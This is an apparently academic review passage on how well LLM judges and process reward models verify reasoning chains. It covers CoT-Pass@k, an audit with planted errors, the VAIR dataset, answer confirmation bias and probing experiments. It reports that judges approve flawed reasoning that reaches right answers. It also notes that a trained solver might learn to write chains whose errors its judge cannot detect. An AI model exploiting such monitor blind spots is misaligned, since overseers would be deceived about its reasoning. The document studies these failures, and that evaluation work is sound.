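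The part-time checker has the same form. Its chance of missing an error is 1 in half of its judgments and 0.4 in the rest, so the average is 0.7 and the average square is 0.58, which is higher than the square of the average, 0.49. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are right at the start and the judge accepts 30% of wrong ones. Assuming that the checks are independent then understates the failure rate after five checks by a factor of 20. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data.

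A plateau can therefore occur because the judge skips the steps in some of its judgments, or because some chains contain only errors it cannot detect. The pass-rate curve looks the same in both cases, but judging each chain twice would distinguish them. With one planted error per chain, a judge that skips half of its checks at random would pass the same chain twice 44% of the time. A judge that cannot detect half of the errors and catches the rest 60% of the time would do so 52% of the time.

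In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran repeated checks of this kind on moral reasoning about images, giving a judge each flawed chain five times, with 50 chains for each type of error. The judge caught contradictions every time. It caught missing steps in only 28.4% of calls, and it failed all five times on 58% of the chains with a missing step. If each call had independently had a 28.4% chance of catching the missing step, that figure would have been only about 19%. Most of these misses were therefore systematic, and another attempt would not have fixed them.

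*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a similar pattern in whole papers. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 of the 100 errors, and running the same models three times found no more. If each run had an independent 71% chance of finding each error, three runs would have found about 98. All the systems missed seven of the errors, but less than one such error would be expected if the systems missed errors independently at their measured rates. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and used a language model to match the systems' comments to the planted errors, with a person only spot-checking the matches.

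Litvak's worst system found 30 of the errors. But a judge with an independent 30% chance of catching each error would miss all ten errors in a paper less than 3% of the time. It would look almost perfect on an accept-or-reject test with ten errors per paper, so testing with many errors per paper can hide a judge's weakness.

### Errors that affect each other

The models also assume that a judge notices each error independently of the others. Two errors can be easier to catch than either alone if they contradict each other. If the pencil solution gives the number of boxes the teacher bought as 5 in one step and 3 in a later one, a judge can see the conflict without looking at the problem. The pass rate then falls faster than the inattentive model predicts.

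A second change can also hide the first. If 4 × 12 = 48 becomes 4 × 12 = 46, the result no longer matches the next line, 48 − 18 = 30. Changing that line to 46 − 18 = 28 hides the error from a judge that only compares neighbouring lines. Changing it to 46 − 18 = 30 instead adds a second arithmetic error and restores the right answer. A judge that checks only the final answer would reject the solution ending in 28 and accept the one ending in 30, so its pass rate would rise with the error count.

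This can make a curve rise, but it does not readily explain GPT-4o's jump. The statements in Tu and colleagues' passage concern unrelated facts, so making one false neither hides nor exposes an error in another.

### Errors that make the text longer

If each planted error adds a sentence, texts with more errors are also longer, which may change both f and d. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3.0 Pro found errors planted in documents. The model found 50% of them in single documents, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large batches. On the large batches, it also reported errors that were in none of the documents. These batches are much longer than most reasoning chains, but the result shows that a low pass rate on long texts could be misleading. A judge that rejected every text in which it reported an error could have a low pass rate while finding almost none of the planted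 errors.

Tu and colleagues kept the length of their passage nearly constant by changing statements already in it. If they had instead added a new false sentence each time and used the original chain as the control, a judge that could not recognise any false statement would still have produced a downward slope that looked like error detection. Qwen3-8B, for example, lost 30 points when four true sentences were added. Spread evenly, that is a loss of 9.5% per true sentence, more than the 6% per false statement in the inattentive fit.

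## Does the judge check the reasoning or the final answer?

In the most direct test of this question, two of three judges responded mostly to the final answer, and none reliably noticed a wrong step. The test comes from *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026), an audit of the judge behind the metric CoT-Pass@k. The researchers put one wrong number into the middle of solutions with correct answers, and all three judges accepted the altered solutions about as often as the originals.

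### How CoT-Pass@k works

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k solutions sampled from a solver has the right answer. To estimate it for one question, an experimenter samples G solutions and counts the number C that have the right answer. Wen and colleagues keep the usual formula but replace C with D, the number of solutions that have both the right answer and an approved chain:

Pass@k = 1 − (G − C choose k) / (G choose k)

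CoT-Pass@k = 1 − (G − D choose k) / (G choose k)

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. Suppose a solver writes four solutions, two of which have the right answer, and the judge approves one of those two. There are six possible pairs of solutions. Only one pair contains no right answer, so Pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. Three pairs leave out the approved solution, so CoT-Pass@2 is 3/6, or 50%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its questions.

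When k equals G, a question counts towards Pass@k if the solver answered it correctly at least once, and towards CoT-Pass@k if the judge approved the chain in at least one of those correct solutions. The gap between the two scores is the share of questions that the solver answered correctly at least once, but never with a chain the judge approved.

The judge is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Taşaltı and colleagues call R1-distill. It sees the question and the solution but no reference solution. The prompt asks for a "strong emphasis on the reasoning process" and tells the judge to check the solution step by step and list any errors, even if the final answer is correct. The judge labels each error as a calculation error, a logical error, a conceptual error, an omission or something else, and then answers yes or no.

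Wen and colleagues combine three judgments of each solution in three ways. The "any" rule accepts a chain of thought if at least one judgment approves it, the "majority" rule if most do, and the "all" rule only if all three do. They reason that, if the judgments are independent, the "all" rule makes wrong approvals much rarer and the "any" rule does the same for wrong rejections.

### The claim about reinforcement learning

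Wen and colleagues built the metric to settle a dispute about training solvers with rewards for right answers. Yue and colleagues (2025) had found that trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up when both had many. They concluded that this training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

Wen and colleagues suspected that the base models were guessing. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers, so a model with 1,024 attempts may reach the right one through bad reasoning. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on Pass@k, which checks only the final answer. On CoT-Pass@k, which also checks the reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on the mathematics sets MATH-500 and AMC23,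 and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning. Let p be the share of sampled chains that are correct, α the chance that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an incorrect one does. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. GRPO compares each solution's reward with that average. On average, a correct chain scores (1 − p)(α − β) above it and an incorrect chain scores p(α − β) below it. If α is larger than β, training favours correct chains even though the reward depends only on the answer.

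This argument doesn't depend on a judge, but the AIME result does. To confirm that the judge was reliable, Wen and colleagues manually inspected cases in which Pass@k was slightly above zero and CoT-Pass@k was zero. In those cases, the judge had rejected every solution with a correct final answer. The inspection can therefore show that the judge's rejections were justified, but not how many flawed chains it approved.

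Wen and colleagues also repeated the AIME comparison with two other judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which approved slightly fewer chains, but the overall result was the same. Taşaltı and colleagues reply that two judges that both go by the final answer would agree for the wrong reason. That is true in general, but Wen and colleagues measured agreement only on solutions with right answers, and judges that went by the answer alone would have approved all of them. These judges rejected some, so they must have shared some other reason for doing so, though not necessarily a sound one.

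### Five versions of each solution

Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 solutions with right answers and made five versions of each. The table shows what each version would look like for the pencil problem.

| Version | Change | Pencil example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 18 = 30. Answer: 30. |
| Wrong number | One number changed in the middle of the chain | 4 × 12 = 46. 48 − 18 = 30. Answer: 30. |
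| Missing end | Last quarter of the chain deleted, answer put back | 4 × 12 = 48. Answer: 30. |
| Wrong answer | Only the final answer changed | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 18 = 30. Answer: 20. |
| Consistent wrong answer | Right answer replaced by the same wrong one throughout | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 18 = 20. Answer: 20. |

The solutions came from Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote long chains of reasoning before answering. They covered the AIME 2026 problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, a Turkish olympiad and Portuguese school exams. A simple program planted the errors, so the edits didn't depend on a language model. Each wrong number was one or two higher or lower than the original, had two of its digits swapped, or had one digit changed. The number changed in the middle of the chain was between 40% and 70% of the way through and never appeared in the question or the answer.

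R1-distill and two larger judges, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged every version three times with the original prompt. The prompt for Turkish and Portuguese problems also named the language and told the judge to ignore it. These are the pass rates in per cent under the majority rule.

| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.9 | 97.8 | 90.1 |
| Wrong number | 93.1 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
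| Missing end | 85.1 | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| Wrong answer | 18.1 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| Consistent wrong answer | 24.6 | 54.2 | 61.8 |

The wrong number had no measurable effect. Net discrimination was slightly below zero for all three judges. The confidence intervals rule out a change of more than 1.5 points in either direction for V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, and of more than about 5 points for R1-distill. The pass rate stayed within four points of the clean control on each of the five benchmarks, and the AIME results were similar in all three languages.

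Deleting the last quarter of the chain lowered pass rates by 3 to 8 points. Taşaltı and colleagues regard this as an upper limit on the judges' sensitivity to missing steps, because the cut leaves a visible break before the answer. Mittal and Arike found a similar weakness in their three judges, which gave chains high marks for completeness even when large parts were missing.

Changing only the final answer led to a drop of 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6. Being able to detect wrong answers doesn't help the judge in CoT-Pass@k, because software checks solutions against an answer key and removes the wrong ones first. The judge only sees solutions like those in the first three rows, where its verdict hardly depended on the state of the reasoning.

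### Why the consistent wrong answer matters

A judge that rejects a wrong answer may have checked the steps, solved the problem itself, or only detected that the stated answer differs from the last line of the chain. The two versions with wrong answers help distinguish these possibilities.

- If a judge checks every step, it should reject the consistent version at least as often. In the pencil example, 48 − 18 = 20 is a false line that the plain version does not have.
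- If it compares the answer with its own, it should reject both versions equally often.
- If it compares the answer with the chain, it should reject the plain version and accept the consistent one.

Only the last of these predicts a higher pass rate for the consistent version. V4-Flash's pass rate rose from 18.1% to 24.6%, and Qwen3.6's from 34.3% to 54.2%. Neither rise is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.0024 for V4-Flash, far smaller for Qwen3.6). The result also counts against the idea that these judges accept a solution with one error but reject one with several. The consistent version replaces the right value with the wrong one everywhere, so a judge like that should accept it less often.

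Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that agreement between chain and answer dominates the verdicts of both judges. This seems too strong for V4-Flash. If agreement dominated, the consistent version would pass about as often as the clean one, but V4-Flash's pass rate recovered only 6.5 of the 75 points it had lost. V4-Flash still rejected three quarters of the consistent wrong answers, and on the Turkish olympiad it rejected them more often than the plain ones. Qwen3.6's pass rate recovered 20 of the 64 points it had lost. Agreement with the chain clearly influences both judges, but V4-Flash must usually have rejected answers on some other basis, perhaps by working out the right answer itself.

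The size of the error also mattered. When the consistent wrong answer was within 1% of the right one, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of the solutions and V4-Flash accepted 34%. When it was more than twice the right answer, Qwen3.6 accepted 26% and V4-Flash accepted 9%. By contrast, every judge accepted at least 86% of the solutions with the wrong number in the middle of the chain, whatever the size of the error.

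R1-distill behaved differently. It accepted 70.6% of the plain wrong answers and 61.8% of the consistent ones, and a judge that checked the steps would also accept more of the plain ones. But it missed the wrong number in the middle of the chain, as the other judges did, and accepted most wrong answers, so it neither checked the steps reliably nor judged by the final answer. It may have approved almost anything that looked like a proper solution, but Taşaltı and colleagues examined only its pass rates, not its explanations, and leave the question open. This matters because Wen and colleagues used R1-distill as the judge for their main results.

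### Three votes instead of one

The other two voting rules did not help the judges find the wrong number. The table gives pass rates in per cent under the "any" and "all" rules.

| Version | V4-Flash, any | V4-Flash, all | Qwen3.6, any | Qwen3.6, all | R1-distill, any | R1-distill, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.2 | 89.2 | 99.4 | 81.2 | 96.9 | 36.4 |
| Wrong number | 96.1 | 90.1 | 99.2 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 42.2 |
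| Missing end | 89.3 | 78.8 | 93.9 | 69.2 | 92.1 | 67.4 |
| Wrong answer | 47.2 | 6.4 | 67.2 | 7.8 | 91.9 | 28.3 |
| Consistent wrong answer | 49.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 27.8 | 80.3 | 23.1 |

The "all" rule makes V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 much better at catching wrong answers, but CoT-Pass@k does not need the judge to do this. The rule lowers the pass rate for chains with a wrong number about as much as for clean chains, so the judges' net discrimination between the two stays near zero.

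Repeated votes also removed fewer mistakes than independent votes would have, because V4-Flash tended to give the same chain the same verdict each time. A single V4-Flash judgment approved a chain with a wrong number about 93% of the time. Three independent judgments would all have approved it about 81% of the time, but all three approved it 90.1% of the time.

Under the "all" rule, R1-distill accepted 67.4% of the chains with a missing end but only 36.4% of the clean ones. This rule counts a judgment without a usable verdict as a rejection, and 16.5% of R1-distill's judgments lacked one. It may have accepted more of the shortened chains because they caused fewer of these failures. Qwen3.6 gave no usable verdict in 8.5% of its judgments, so part of its apparent strictness under this rule also comes from missing verdicts. The majority rule ignores missing verdicts.

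R1-distill was also the least consistent of the three when it gave a verdict. Among clean solutions with three usable verdicts, its verdicts differed on 22%, compared with 7% for V4-Flash and 2% for Qwen3.6.

### What this does to the metric

If judges approve nearly every chain with a right answer, CoT-Pass@k should be almost the same as Pass@k. Taşaltı and colleagues tested this on unedited solutions from four older Qwen2.5 solvers and six newer solvers from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. Each solver attempted every question 64 times, and Qwen3.6 was the main judge.

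| | Older solvers | Newer solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Right-answer solutions approved | 61.6% | 94.8% |
| Pass@1 minus CoT-Pass@1 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Pass@64 minus CoT-Pass@64 | 19.7 points | 4.1 points |

The gap at one attempt is almost the same for both groups because the older solvers had few right answers for the judge to reject. From the counts Taşaltı and colleagues report, the older solvers were right in 7% of their attempts, and the judge rejected 38% of those correct solutions, or 2.7% of all their attempts. The newer solvers were right in 38% of their attempts, and the judge rejected 5% of those, or 2.0% of all their attempts.

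With 64 attempts, a question adds to the gap only if the judge rejects every right solution to it. Older solvers typically produced no more than eight right solutions to the questions they got right, and the judge rejected them all in 80 of 116 such cases. Newer solvers typically produced at least 33, and the judge rejected them all in only 1 of 287 cases. The number of right solutions does not fully explain the difference, because when a question had just one or two, the judge approved 23% of those from older solvers and 66% of those from newer ones.

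The fall from 19.7 to 4.1 points does not by itself show that the judge is bad. The newer solvers may reason better, in which case even a perfect judge would find little to reject. Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge that they compared different model families and did not isolate a cause. However, the planted errors show why a small gap is hard to interpret, since it could mean either that the chains are sound or that the judge missed their errors.

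Part of the remaining gap comes from limits on how much the judge can write. A judge that runs out of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) before reaching a verdict cannot approve the solution. On the newer solvers' longer chains, the gap was 5.7 points with Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it as the judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6 on the same solutions. Counting Gemma's unfinished judgments as approvals removes 92.7% of its gap.

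The solver's token limit affected the scores far more. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised it from 16,384 to 65,536 on the English AIME, the Pass@64 of both Qwen3.5 solvers rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. The gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 under Qwen3.6 stayed at zero.

### Was the wrong number a harmless slip?

The pencil solution has two steps, so an error in either one matters. The solutions in the audit had median lengths of 3,700 tokens on the Portuguese exams and 12,000 to 24,000 on the other benchmarks. In a solution that long, one wrong number might not affect the answer, because the solver could have later abandoned that attempt or reached the answer another way. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps depended on the numbers they changed. Similarly, a long solution with its end removed may have established the answer before the cut.

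They reply that a judge that merely tolerates slips would not accept more solutions when the wrong answer appears throughout the chain. This argument is convincing for Qwen3.6, which accepted more than half of the solutions in which the wrong value reached the final answer, but less so for V4-Flash, which rejected most of them. It does not show for either judge that the number in the middle of the chain mattered.

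Another reply is that if a judge saw the wrong number and approved the chain anyway, it ignored the prompt's instructions. The prompt makes judges list the errors they find, so those lists should show how often they noticed the number, but Taşaltı and colleagues don't report this count.

For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the confidence intervals put the fall in pass rate at no more than 1.5 points. If harmless edits do not affect the pass rate, the whole fall comes from harmful ones. These judges then caught at most 3% of the harmful edits if half of all edits were harmful, and at most 15% if one in ten was. They could have caught half of the harmful edits only if at least 97% of all edits were harmless. That is hard to believe for the shorter exam solutions, though perhaps less so for chains of 20,000 tokens. The objection that some edits were harmless therefore casts doubt on how many serious errors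 the judges missed, but the judges are probably still poor checkers of reasoning.

### Would a stronger judge do better?

Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any company's flagship model. They cite Sun and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier judges rated as flawless up to half of the solutions that had right answers but invalid reasoning. This suggests that better models have the same weakness, but not that their net discrimination would also be zero.

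Mittal and Arike's results suggest that they would not, since their best judge scored 53.8 points on complete chains. The comparison is not fair, because Mittal and Arike rewrote whole steps in much shorter solutions. The difference could come from the judges, the errors or the length of the chains. This objection stands, and the audit is best read as evidence about three openly available models finding small errors in long solutions.

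### The chains that judges did reject

Qwen3.6 rejected 38% of the older solvers' solutions that had the right answer, and Gemma rejected 37%. A judge that looked only at the answer would have accepted nearly all of them. Unfinished judgments do not explain these rejections, since counting them as approvals would still leave at least 15.2 points of the 19.7-point gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64.

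Some of these rejections were probably well founded. Wen and colleagues show a solution in which Qwen2.5-32B, asked to find a bound for the diagonal of a rhombus, assumed the rhombus was a square and still reached the right answer, 480. R1-distill objected that a rhombus need not have equal diagonals. In another solution, Qwen2.5-32B expanded (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b) incorrectly, and R1-distill supplied the correct expansion. These solutions are short, and the mistake in each affects the lines that follow. In the audit, the lines after the wrong number still used the correct number.

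Taşaltı and colleagues accept that the metric separates the older solvers, but argue that its result depends on the solver and judge. They planted errors only in chains from newer solvers, so they did not measure how well the judges check chains from older ones. This weakens Wen and colleagues' claim about reinforcement learning but does not refute it, because their base model belonged to the older Qwen2.5 family.

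If R1-distill missed errors equally often in the chains of the base model and the trained model, both scores would be too high, but the trained model could still be ahead because its reasoning was better. The comparison would be misleading if training had made errors harder for the judge to find. Wen and colleagues note that the solver may have learned to write chains in which R1-distill cannot identify any error. Planting the same kinds of error in chains from Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B would test this directly.

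## Why do judges accept bad reasoning that reaches the right answer?

A judge that can solve a problem may work out the answer, see that the solution reaches the same one, and approve the steps without much scrutiny. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, call this "answer confirmation bias". Their experiments show that judges often accept flawed solutions with right answers, and that the answer influences the verdict. This bias is probably not the only cause, because judges may also be less strict than the experimenters about what counts as a flaw.

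### Four flaws that leave the answer alone

Sun and colleagues built VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), a dataset of 1,001 flawed solutions that still reach the expected answer. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, a newer collection of model-written solutions. Each item has one of four flaws, which appear in roughly equal numbers, and the researchers checked every item by hand. The table shows what each flaw would look like in the pencil problem.

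| Flaw | Change | Pencil example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | One fact deleted from the question | The question no longer says that the teacher hands out 18 pencils, but the solution still subtracts 18. |
| Shuffled steps | Same steps in random order | 48 − 18 = 30. 4 × 12 = 48. Answer: 30. |
| Missing step | One essential step deleted | 4 × 12 = 48. Answer: 30. |
| Circular argument | Solution replaced by empty assertion | The number left must be 30, since only 30 fits what the teacher bought and handed out. Answer: 30. |

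These flaws all differ from the error that judges missed in the audit of CoT-Pass@k, which was a wrong number. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the circular solutions and was told to sound authoritative and avoid real arithmetic.

The judges gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3, where 3 meant entirely correct. Sun and colleagues counted a mark as right if a sound solution received 3 or a flawed one received less. The prompt contained a marking scheme and six examples. In these examples, a shuffled solution received 1 and a solution with an invented premise received 0. No example showed a missing step or a circular argument, although the scheme listed logical leaps as a reason for a mark of 1.

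The study also used two control sets of 861 solutions each. One paired the original problems with correct reference solutions to measure the false-alarm rate. The other contained solutions by Gemini 3 Flash in which both the steps and the answer were wrong. The judges also had to solve the same 861 problems themselves.

### Results for nine judges

Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and caught at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse on the flawed solutions with right answers. The table lists the two best and three worst results, and the other four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) fell in between.

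| Judge | Detection rate on VAIR |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| o1 | 25.2% |

The false-alarm rates were between 3.4% and 9.5%, so net discrimination was at least 73.9 points for Claude Fable 5 and at most 21.8 for o1. Even o1 did better than the judges in the audit did on wrong numbers.

Most of the judges recognised circular arguments. Many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. They also missed more flaws in the harder MATH problems than in GSM8K.

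The wrong-answer control is an imperfect comparison because its solutions differ from VAIR in the kind of flaw as well as in the answer. Gemini could make any plausible mistake in them, such as using a wrong formula or misreading the problem. The solutions could also differ in style, so Sun and colleagues had Gemini write 240 new wrong solutions that imitated the reference solutions. Five judges still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them. Style therefore explains little of the difference in detection rates, though the kind of flaw may explain more.

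### People on the same task

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 adults in the United States. Each solved three school word problems from GSM8K and marked nine solutions, using the same marking scheme and examples given to the models.

| Task | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% |
| Marking sound solutions | 83.1% |
| Marking wrong steps with a wrong answer | 80.3% |
| Marking flawed steps with a right answer | 74.5% |

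People were 6.3 points worse at marking the VAIR solutions than at solving problems. For GPT-5, the gap was at least 43 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that people judge reasoning nearly as well as they produce it, while models are much better at producing it than at judging it.

This doesn't make people better judges than the best models. They gave less than full marks to 16.9% of the sound solutions, so their net discrimination was 57.6 points. Claude Fable 5 scored at least 16 points higher, on a set that included harder problems. But a right answer seems to have misled people less. Their detection rate was 5.8 points lower when the answer was right than when it was wrong. The gap was at least 14 points for Claude Fable 5 and 45.8 for GPT-5. One reason may be that people solved only four in five problems, so they knew the right answer less often.

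People were also close to chance at detecting missing steps. If that means they flagged about half of the solutions with missing steps, they still flagged them far more often than sound solutions.

People spent less time marking solutions than solving problems, but the models wrote more when judging VAIR solutions than when solving problems. Lack of effort therefore probably doesn't explain the models' mistakes.

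### Models that score each step

Process reward models score individual steps, but in one test they still caught fewer flawed solutions when the final answer was right. Sun and colleagues tested three such models, along with Jev, a model that reads a whole solution and gives a probability for each mark from 0 to 3. The four models caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the VAIR solutions, which reach the right answer, and between 69.5% and 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers. They caught 74% to 91% of circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of missing steps.

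Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, score each step using only the text up to that point. If one of them misses a gap in the middle of a solution, the final answer cannot be the reason, because it comes later in the text. Missing steps must therefore be hard to detect even when the final answer is not available.

Sun and colleagues suggest that these models give too little weight to whether the earlier text supports a step that looks fine on its own. They also suspect the training labels, which developers often generate automatically by having a solver continue from a step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong solver can fill a gap or sort out scrambled steps and still reach the right answer, so the flawed step receives a good label. In that case, the final answer would influence the model through its training. They did not test either idea.

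### What judges write as they check

To see how the judges went wrong, Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 label the reasoning that they wrote before their verdicts. One label described the method. In "independent solving", the judge solves the problem first and compares answers, and in "step tracing", it goes through the solution line by line. The other label described the response to the flaw:

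- **Blind endorsement:** the judge misses the flaw completely.
- **Forced rationalisation:** the judge notices something odd but invents a justification for it.
- **Strict rejection:** the judge identifies the flaw and lowers the mark.

In one problem, Jeff has 60 matchbox vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, so he has 20 trucks. The circular solution contains no derivation of this number, only an appeal to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", a claim that the number of trucks is necessarily 20, and a claim that with any other number the collection would not be the one described.

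GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks. The judge solved t + 2t = 60, where t is the number of trucks, and got t = 20. It then credited the student with equivalent reasoning and dismissed the invented principles as unnecessary but harmless. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled this step tracing with forced rationalisation, because the student had never written the equation.

The example is a little less clear-cut than its label suggests. The solution does describe 20 as the number that, when doubled for the cars, completes the set of 60. That is roughly the equation in words, but without the steps to solve it. GPT-6 Astra supplied the missing derivation and gave the student credit for it.

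Across the dataset, judges often solved the problem independently and then endorsed or excused the flaw. When the answer was wrong, forced rationalisation largely disappeared. This pattern fits answer confirmation bias, but the labels are not very reliable, because they agreed with manual labels on only about 74% of 100 examples. In the manual labels, 62 of those examples were step tracing and 65 were strict rejection, so always choosing the most common label would have agreed almost as often.

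The labelling prompt also told Claude Haiku 5.5 that the solution contained a deliberate flaw. The prompt defined independent solving as working out the answer and then glossing over the student's steps, so the definition already includes the failure. Only summaries of the closed models' reasoning were available. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect what determines a verdict, so they also examined the internals of four open models.

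### Looking for validity inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from these numbers whether the reasoning is valid. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If it works on new examples, the activations contain information about validity in a simple form, though the model may not use it.

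Sun and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each solution, just before the judge began to write. They divided the solutions into three groups.

| Group | Reasoning | Answer | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | Right | Accepts |
| B | Flawed | Right | Accepts |
| C | Flawed | Right | Rejects |

Sun and colleagues trained a probe on groups A and C. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified up to about 89% of new examples from these groups. On group B, the wrongly accepted solutions, its accuracy fell below 50%, so it classified most of them as valid. They conclude that right answers can corrupt the model's representation of bad reasoning.

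That conclusion goes beyond the data. All three groups have right answers, yet the judge rejected group C, so the answer alone cannot explain why group B looks different. The probe may also have learned to predict the judge's verdict instead of the reasoning's validity, since the two always coincide in groups A and C. It would then call everything in group B valid, because the judge accepted all of it. A probe trained on all three groups partly answers this objection, because it was still close to chance on group B.

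Sun and colleagues also applied probes at ten points while the judge was writing its check. For group B, the estimated probability that the judge considered the solution valid started near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. They interpret this as the answer gradually overriding the judge's doubts. However, group B contains only cases in which the judge accepted the solution, so we would expect some rise whatever the cause.

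### Swapping the answer's activations

A probe can find information in a model, but it can't show that the information affects the verdict. Activation patching can. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. The model reads one version of a text, and the researchers store the activations of the part they want to study.
2. The model reads a different version, which gives a baseline.
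3. The model reads the second version again, but the researchers replace the activations of that part with the stored ones.

If the output moves towards that of the first run, the replaced part influences it.

Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the judge had accepted and made a copy of each with the answer raised by one. In the pencil problem, 30 would become 31. They ran the judge on the altered copy, saved its activations at the answer, and inserted them at the same position in a run on the original. The text still said 30, but the activations there were those for 31. The judge then wrote its check and gave a verdict. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that changed from acceptance to rejection.

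| Judge | Answer changed in the text | All layers patched | One layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The single layer was the one where the probe had been most accurate. Unlike the comparison between VAIR and the wrong-answer control, this experiment keeps the reasoning the same and changes only the answer, so it is the best evidence that the answer affects the verdict.

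But a flip does not mean that the judge has noticed the bad reasoning. The patch replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so a perfect judge would then reject even a flawlessly reasoned solution. In one example, GPT-oss-20B accepted an empty argument for simplifying an algebraic expression. After the patch, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and this still counted as strict rejection.

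So the experiment shows that judges reject wrong answers, as they did when the audit of CoT-Pass@k edited the answers, but not that they would notice the flaws without the right answer to distract them. One could test this by deleting the final answer and asking the judge whether the remaining steps are sound, but Sun and colleagues do not report such a test.

With all layers patched, between 14% and 48% of the solutions still passed, although they now combined bad reasoning with activations for a wrong answer. In these cases, the judge accepted bad reasoning without a right answer. Sun and colleagues say that the answer is only one cause, and that it acts together with flaws that models tend to overlook.

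Flip rates ranged from 40.0% to 66.7% across the four flaws, with no significant differences. (Qwen3-235B's rates here are close to its single-layer result, so they probably come from patching one layer.) The flips for missing premises are hard to explain by the judge solving the problem itself. If the pencil question does not say how many pencils the teacher hands out, a judge can't work out that 30 is right and 31 is wrong, but it could still see that 31 does not match the line 48 − 18 = 30. At least some of the flips may therefore come from the judge comparing the answer with the chain rather than with its own solution.

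### Did the judges see the flaw and excuse it?

Sun and colleagues compared three open judges' detection rates for each flaw with the accuracy of a probe trained on all three groups. The figures are percentages.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B, judge | GPT-oss-20B, probe | Qwen3-4B, judge | Qwen3-4B, probe | Qwen3-235B, judge | Qwen3-235B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7 | 97.3 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
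| Missing premise | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8 | 84.0 | 17.2 | 84.1 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Missing step | 41.1 | 56.9 | 13.7 | 65.5 | 37.5 | 70.0 |

The largest gaps are for shuffled steps. GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8% of these solutions, but the probe classified 84.0% correctly. If both figures refer to the same solutions, the probe detected at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the judge accepted. The near-chance result for group B as a whole probably hides this difference between flaws.

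Sun and colleagues see the gap as a sign of answer confirmation bias, in which the model detects the disorder but excuses it because the answer is right. Another possible explanation is that the model does not regard disorder as an error. In one problem, about finishing a 52-hour show, the solution gives the correct calculations in a scrambled order. GPT-5.4 wrote that the order was "not ideal" but found no real logical flaw. This view is defensible, since the calculations are all true and together establish the answer. However, the prompt included a scrambled solution that had earned 1 out of 3, so GPT-5.4 did not apply the standard it had been given.

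The standard is less clear for missing steps. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40 and then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops, without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 assumed that the student had done this step in their head and gave full marks. Many teachers would probably do the same, and the people in the study were close to chance at detecting this kind of flaw. Part of the models' low detection rate may therefore reflect disagreement about how much a solution has to show.

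The two explanations make different predictions. If a judge applies a laxer standard when the answer is right, it should identify a missing step when asked directly but still give full marks. If the right answer keeps the judge from detecting the gap, it should answer that nothing is missing, and it should find more gaps when the answer is removed.

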